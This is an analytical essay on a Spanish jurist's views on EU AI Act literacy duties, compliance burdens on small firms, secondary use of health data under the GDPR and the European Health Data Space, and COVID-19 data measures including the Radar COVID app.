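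In his "plug and play" post, Martínez gives an example he admits is far-fetched. A junior hospital doctor does not want to wake the senior doctor every fifteen minutes, so he signs up for a language model that suggests diagnoses. Nobody has planned for that use in Spain, and the doctor does not yet have the experience to tell when the model is wrong. He means well, but a patient may come to harm. The hospital might also be liable for *culpa in vigilando*, or failure to supervise properly.

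Martínez thinks such unofficial use is common. In a post for datos.gob.es on 7 May 2025, he cites surveys suggesting that 78% of workers in Spain use their own AI tools at work. In the same paragraph, he writes that about a third use AI in their daily work. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though the 78% may describe only people who already use AI. Even so, employees can easily paste confidential documents into a chatbot their employer doesn't know about, and he wants organisations to train all their staff, starting with management. He also wants employers to protect workers who disagree with an AI system's output and report a problem.

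He contrasts Article 4 with the GDPR, where the duty to train staff is mostly implicit and many organisations merely have new employees sign a list of security rules. He calls the AI Act's duty "non-negotiable and imperative". That overstates even the original wording, which required only best efforts. The penalty he mentions, from the Spanish bill, is for breaking Article 26.2, which requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would not apply to an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters.

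The omnibus has since softened Article 4, though less than the Commission had proposed. Under the draft quoted in ECIJA's *The importance of AI literacy despite the regulatory simplification of the RIA*, the Commission and member states would only have encouraged companies to train their staff. The final regulation keeps a duty on companies, but they must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", as quoted by the company blog 9am.works. It adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

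Employers can now comply more easily without making sure that their staff have learned anything, which undercuts the protection Martínez saw in the article. But the new version also requires the Commission and member states to help companies meet the duty, and he had been asking for that kind of public support.

The link Martínez draws between training and harm is plausible, but training can prevent only some harm. A well-trained recruiter may still miss a bias that shows up only across thousands of applications. Martínez accepts that harm can happen anyway, so he also wants plans for shutting systems down or handing control to a person.

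### Small firms and digital sovereignty

He worries mainly that only some companies will be able to afford to comply with the Act. Large companies will have extra work, such as labelling and validating data sets, but they can standardise it. Small firms that do not yet comply even with the GDPR are worse off, and he tells them to ask whether they are ready for AI before asking whether they need it.

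He concludes that, without public investment, only companies with enough capital and scale will meet the European standard, and that these will be foreign. Europe wants to regain its digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on, but its own law could strengthen its competitors. Torrijos corrected him on one point, saying that those companies would have the advantage because they are bigger, whatever country they come from, and Martínez agreed.

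Her correction matters for policy, since a large European company would have the same advantage over a small one. The threat to sovereignty arises because so many of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese.

Martínez bases this argument on experience and gives no compliance costs. His May 2025 post cites Eurostat figures showing that 13.5% of European companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, compared with 41% of large ones. But the Act's first duties did not apply until February 2025, so the law can hardly have caused that gap, though it could widen it.

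He hopes that other EU laws will help small firms by giving them access to data they could not collect themselves, but says he does not know whether this will succeed. He mentions the Data Governance Act, which promotes data sharing, and the Data Act, which lets people retrieve their data and pass them on. The rules may change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed merging the main parts of the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, according to datos.gob.es. It also proposed amending the GDPR to clarify when companies may rely on "legitimate interest", rather than consent, to train AI on personal data.

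The burden could be lightened if it is too heavy for small firms. The objection is that this would weaken protection, since a biased hiring tool does an applicant the same harm whatever the size of the company that made it. Torrijos comes close to this objection in the podcast. She says people in Europe assume that social scoring and mass facial recognition will not happen to them, but "when you don't regulate it, that's when it happens".

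The objection does not defeat Martínez's argument, because he asks for help in meeting the duties, not exemptions from them. It is more of a problem for the omnibus. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and promises relief "without reducing the level of protection". Yet job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the high-risk safeguards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the other side, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain. Both criticisms can be right, because a delay leaves people with less protection now and does little to make compliance cheaper later.

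### What AESIA offers, and his two futures

In the podcast, Martínez complained that new AI entrepreneurs had no guided models to use. AESIA, which Spain created in 2023, has since published 16 guides. The guides came out of a pilot "sandbox", a controlled setting in which developers and officials worked out how to apply the Act to real systems.

One guide has decision trees that help a company find out whether, say, its hiring system is high-risk. Others cover data, human oversight, cybersecurity and technical documentation. The last explains how a company can use 13 checklists to find gaps in its compliance and plan improvements. The guides are not binding, and HSF Kramer reports that AESIA expects to update them for the omnibus.

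The guides are, at least in principle, the usable models he asked for. A small firm still needs someone with the time and knowledge to work through them, and they do not provide the public investment he considers essential.

At the end of the podcast he described two possible futures for AI in Europe, both drawn from his experience of data protection. He expects the dark one if regulators impose standards that companies and universities cannot meet. In the promising one, regulation adapts and public policy helps people build the capacity to meet the standards. European companies then sell the same kinds of product as their competitors, but theirs are safe, responsible and reliable. Torrijos largely agreed, but expected a darker period of adjustment before things improved.

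He thinks much depends on how regulators behave, as he did in his 2019 criticism of the authorities. But money matters at least as much by his own argument about small firms, because even a helpful regulator cannot pay a company's legal fees.

The AEPD's attitude shows some signs of the better future. Its head, Cotino, said in November 2025 that the agency was there to facilitate AI with safeguards, not to keep refusing it. The agency was finishing an internal AI policy that assessed more than 25 uses, many of them common in other public bodies. But a regulator can be supportive more easily before it has to enforce anything, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027.

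## How far does he think health data may be used, in research and in an epidemic?

Martínez thinks researchers should be able to reuse patients' records on a large scale without asking each patient again, provided that strong safeguards protect patients' identities. During the COVID-19 epidemic, he argued that existing law authorised the data use needed to fight it. Both positions rely on exceptions in the GDPR and the 2018 data-protection law, so much of the dispute is about how broadly to read those exceptions.

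### Research without fresh consent

Rodríguez Ayuso (2021) explains in *Estado de alarma y protección de la privacidad en tiempos de pandemia* that, under the GDPR, anyone who wants to use health data needs both an ordinary legal ground, such as a task in the public interest, and an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Consent is one exception. Others cover public health and scientific research, but these depend on EU or national legislation that provides safeguards, so a hospital cannot rely on them just by declaring that its project serves the public.

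The seventeenth additional provision of Spain's 2018 data protection law allows health research on pseudonymised data. In a hospital, for example, one team replaces each patient's name with a code and keeps the key that links codes to names. A separate research team receives only the coded records, and must expressly promise confidentiality and undertake not to identify anyone. The project also needs an impact assessment and a prior report from a research ethics committee. The team that holds the key may use it to identify patients if the research reveals a real and specific danger to someone's health, such as an undetected tumour.

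The same provision lets researchers reuse data in fields related to the one a patient originally agreed to. In exceptionally serious public-health situations, it also lets health authorities carry out studies without consent. Ausín and Andreu Martínez (2020), in *Ética y protección de datos de salud en contexto de pandemia*, note that these studies may use data on identified people. This exception covers only public bodies, so a drug company would need another legal basis.

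Martínez's university chair considers the rules on health data good but thinks people apply them too timidly. The Universitat de València's *COVID-19. Estrategias investigación en salud*, the programme for an event the chair held in July 2020, calls for a "reasonable, intelligent and proportional" reading of the rules. It argues that the epidemic had shown the value of comparing one patient with thousands or even millions of others, and of adding social, economic and climate data. The programme is unsigned, but Martínez gave the event's first talk, on a model for health-data research.

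In June 2026 he made a more detailed case under his own name, in response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on guidelines for scientific research. The Board brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. In *Contribution to Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research*, Martínez (2026) objects that it expects researchers to foresee too much. They would have to know in advance roughly what they will study, which data they need and how long they will keep them. But machine learning can turn up hypotheses that nobody had in mind when the data were collected, and he thinks a data set may be valuable for that reason.

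He therefore wants a "dynamic" application of data minimisation and of purpose limitation, the GDPR's rule that data serve a stated purpose. This fits poorly with his 2019 method, in which the purpose determines how much data a team may use. If the purpose stays open, it is hard to say that any data are unnecessary. He proposes instead to control who can use the data and how, and to review periodically whether keeping them is still necessary. That would give researchers more freedom, but patients would have to trust the people running the controls.

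The Board's guidelines introduce some flexibility with a "broad consent" that lets patients authorise future research linked to a particular disease, according to apd.cat's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research* (2026). Martínez wants more flexibility than this for research that crosses disciplines.

### HealthData 29 and the cancer images

He has worked on projects to put these rules into practice. One of them, HealthData 29, shared an AEPD award in 2021 and combines a legal guide to sharing health data with a repository for the data. Fundación 29, the non-profit behind it, aims to help people use AI to make decisions about their own health. Its co-founder Julián Isla, who spoke at the chair's 2020 event, has a son with Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy.

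Sharing data matters for rare diseases because a single hospital may have too few patients to learn much from them. But it is also risky. If a coded record gives a rare diagnosis, a child's age and a small town, a neighbour may be able to identify the child without the key.

The other project is much larger. In the January 2025 podcast on datos.gob.es, Martínez said he was helping to build Cancer Image EU, a European infrastructure for cancer images that did not exist yet. He said the partnership had 76 organisations in 14 countries and was growing to 93. Its aim was a database of 25 million images, with the patients' clinical information, for developing AI. No current count of its members or images has been confirmed.

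His example of what such data could do comes from the Hospital La Fe in Valencia. Researchers there were working with mammograms of women who had attended screening every two years and later developed cancer. They wanted to see whether a model could learn to recognise the small spot the radiologist had missed. Martínez explained that after a warning, doctors would monitor the woman rather than start chemotherapy straight away. He said they could then react early, and the health system would "save 200,000 euros".

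This illustrates a possible benefit. He reported no results from the study, and he did not say where the figure of 200,000 euros came from or whether it was the saving per patient. A model that finds missed cancers may also raise false alarms, and researchers can only measure those by testing it on women who stayed healthy. If it flags too many of these women, the cost of extra scans and biopsies could cancel out the saving, and the false alarms would also cause worry.

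### The European Health Data Space

At present, a hospital can usually decline to share useful data. The European Health Data Space, set up by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will change that. The Council approved the regulation in January 2025 (García Vidal, *Diez cuestiones clave sobre el nuevo Espacio Europeo de Datos de Salud*, 2025). One part gives patients easier access to their own records, including across borders, and the other governs secondary use, meaning use for purposes such as research rather than the patient's own care (Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, 2025).

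For secondary use, a researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body and explain what the data are for. Research and AI training can qualify, but advertising and decisions to refuse someone insurance cannot. If the body grants a permit, the hospital must supply the data. The applicant then works on them in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system from which users may take out only results that contain no personal data. The applicant will receive anonymised data unless they show that the work needs pseudonymised data, and the regulation forbids users to re-identify anyone.

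The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most secondary use under it begins on 26 March 2029. Some categories, including genetic and clinical-trial data, follow in March 2031.

Martínez hopes that the system, like the EU's other data-sharing laws, will promote research and new businesses. He had already examined the draft rules in a 2024 talk. *Building governance for health data spaces and infrastructures* (Martínez Martinez, 2024) starts with the requirements for secure processing environments, then covers different ways of organising a data space and the legal risks.

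The regulation partly addresses his complaint about timid readings of the law, because a hospital's lawyers will no longer be able to block a project just by being cautious. It helps less with the open-ended research he defended in 2026, because applicants must still state a purpose.

It also lets patients opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, which the Spanish rule on pseudonymised data does not. National law may override the opt-out for some important public purposes. Martínez does not discuss the opt-out in his 2026 contribution, but it could matter a great deal to the projects he supports, because a data set becomes less representative if certain groups of patients are more likely to leave.

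### Who controls the data?

Critics worry that patients lose control of their health records and that companies profit from them. In June 2020 two Spanish academics presented opposing views to Congress. In *Entornos de open data y Donantes de datos para la investigación*, Martínez Martínez (2020) proposed open-data environments and a scheme for people to donate their health data, to give researchers easier access to data and encourage innovation and entrepreneurship.

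Two weeks later the bioethicist Itziar de Lecuona warned of markets in personal data "disguised as research and innovation". She argued that the epidemic was a pretext for letting in outside parties interested in personal information (Lecuona Ramirez, 2020). *Review of the methodological, ethical, legal and social issues of research projects*, published two years earlier, had raised the same concern and called on ethics committees to acquire new skills to spot such projects.

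The risk of re-identification adds to the worry. Cotino Hueso (2020) points out in *Inteligencia artificial, big data y aplicaciones contra la COVID-19* that true anonymisation is very difficult, partly because AI can help trace supposedly anonymous data back to people.

Martínez replies in the 2026 contribution that no single technique has to be perfect. He would keep anonymisation as the priority where it is "genuinely achievable". Where it is not, he would combine stronger pseudonymisation, separation between key-holders and researchers, secure environments, restricted access, and contracts that forbid re-identification. He also points out that researchers sometimes need to return to the original data, for instance to check a result or to tell a patient about an unexpected finding.

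He supports this with a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. An EU banking body had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to a consultancy that did not have the key. The Court held that such data are personal for the recipient only if it can reasonably identify the people behind them. Martínez concludes that regulators should look at the actual barriers to identification rather than at the data in the abstract. Under the ruling, though, the data remain personal for whoever holds the key.

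His reply is convincing on re-identification, because a coded scan in a locked system carries far less risk than the same scan on a researcher's laptop. It is less convincing on control, since a patient might object to a company making money from her scan even if nobody there could learn her name. The donor scheme would accommodate that objection if donation were voluntary, but the route without consent does not.

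His proposals may also widen the opening that Lecuona fears. He asks the Board not to define science by features typical of universities, such as independent teams and peer-reviewed publication, because start-ups and industrial laboratories do real research too. The GDPR supports him, as it expressly includes privately funded research. But those features help ethics committees tell a genuine study from commercial data collection, and he does not say what should replace them.

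Spain's Bioethics Committee took a position close to his in April 2020. According to Ausín and Andreu Martínez, it thought prior consent and strict anonymisation mattered less than three other conditions: that the data had a legitimate origin, that the new use was very important for public health, and that outsiders could not discover the patients' identities. The second condition would rule out many commercial projects, which partly answers Lecuona.

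### "To death by data protection"

The argument became urgent in March 2020, when Spain declared a state of alarm. Martínez published *A la muerte por protección de datos* ("To death by data protection") that year and, on 30 March, an article on public health and personal data in the legal newspaper Diario La Ley. Other scholars have summarized the main steps of his argument.

Martínez starts from the Constitution. According to Rodríguez Ayuso, he holds that data protection must be reconciled with the other principles and rights involved, including human dignity, life, physical integrity, public safety and the protection of health. According to Ausín and Andreu Martínez, the Diario La Ley article concludes that fighting an epidemic itself provides legal authority to use data, because the community's vital interests are at stake.

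Existing laws supported his view. The GDPR gives monitoring epidemics as an example of data use that can serve both the public interest and people's vital interests. In Spain, an organic law of 1986 lets health authorities take the measures they need to control people with a communicable disease and their contacts. According to Cotino Hueso, the AEPD relied on that law too, along with the general public-health law of 2011. On this view, officials could phone an infected person's contacts without their consent or a new statute.

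The reasoning can be used to justify broad uses of health data. Rodríguez Ayuso, who shares its starting point, concludes that private companies could also process data about people who were infected or might become so, although the Italian and French authorities disagreed. He writes that it is hard to guarantee the privacy of someone who is not alive to enjoy it, which is true but does not show that any particular use of data will save a life.

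According to Rodríguez Ayuso, José Luis Piñar, a former director of the AEPD, maintains that a state of alarm can limit the exercise of some rights but does not suspend data protection. This is compatible with Martínez's argument, which relied on exceptions within data-protection law. Piñar was reminding the government that the law still applied, while Martínez feared that a bad reading of it would lead to deaths.

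Martínez and Piñar came to similar conclusions about the Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/297/2020, de 27 de marzo* (2020), which commissioned digital tools for managing the crisis. These included an app for people to assess their own symptoms and a study of how the population moved before and during the lockdown. The app could use a person's location only to check that they were in the region they had declared. Many people feared mass surveillance, but Martínez wrote on the Hay Derecho blog that Spain was "very far from the Orwellian apocalypse". Piñar also did not think the order deprived the right to data protection of its substance.

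Cotino quotes both and agrees with them about the order. But he calls it only a first step and says it should have come with a proper legal basis. He is much more demanding about contact-tracing apps. He thinks the 1986 law is too vague to justify a tool that affects the whole population for months, and that a statute, or at least a decree with the force of law, should set out the app's purposes, the limits on people's rights and the safeguards.

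He bases this partly on the Constitutional Court's 2019 ruling on the electoral law, which required a statute to contain its own safeguards. He also points to France, where a law of May 2020 listed four purposes for COVID-19 data, excluded contact-tracing apps from them, and limited the data's use to six months. Spain's decree-law of June 2020 required businesses and other bodies to give health authorities contact details on request, but it had no specific safeguards and did not cover tracing apps.

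Cotino has the better argument about apps. The 1986 law fits a health official following up a known case, because the official is dealing with a particular patient and risk. It does not specify how an app should work on millions of phones or when the authorities must switch it off. Cotino adds that consent does not fully solve the problem, because people may feel pressure to install an app that a government recommends. It is unclear whether Martínez would disagree, since his reported texts from March 2020 are about the order and public-health data in general, and predate Spain's tracing app.

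### Radar COVID

The government's digital administration office began developing that app, Radar COVID, in May 2020 and tested it in July, according to an agreement in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020). The app used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to detect other phones nearby, so it did not need anyone's location. Each phone broadcast random codes that kept changing and stored the codes it received from other phones. A user who tested positive could choose to upload their phone's codes. Other phones then downloaded these codes and compared them with the ones they had stored. A phone warned its owner if it found a long enough contact at close range.

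Because the matching took place on the phones, no central server held a record of who had met whom. Spain had first backed a European project that stored contact records centrally, then switched to this design. The switch reduced the risk of surveillance, but the app still needed enough people to install it. Ausín and Andreu Martínez cite an estimate that such apps needed about 60% of the population to take part, whereas Norway and Singapore had reached about 20%. By July, Cotino was describing Spain's effort as an apparent fiasco compared with Germany's widely downloaded app.

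According to an unsigned page from Martínez's chair on the Universitat de València website, the European debate on mobile apps highlighted the value of data from outside the health system, such as location and mobility data. No text has been found in which Martínez himself gives a view on Radar COVID.

The AEPD reprimanded the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI over the app on 18 February 2022. The AEPD's *Recurso de reposición Nº RR/00189/2022*, which deals with the secretariat's appeal, records breaches of several GDPR articles, including the duties to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently and to be able to prove compliance. The agency did not fine the secretariat because Spanish law does not allow it to fine public bodies of this kind. It is unclear whether the appeal changed the outcome.
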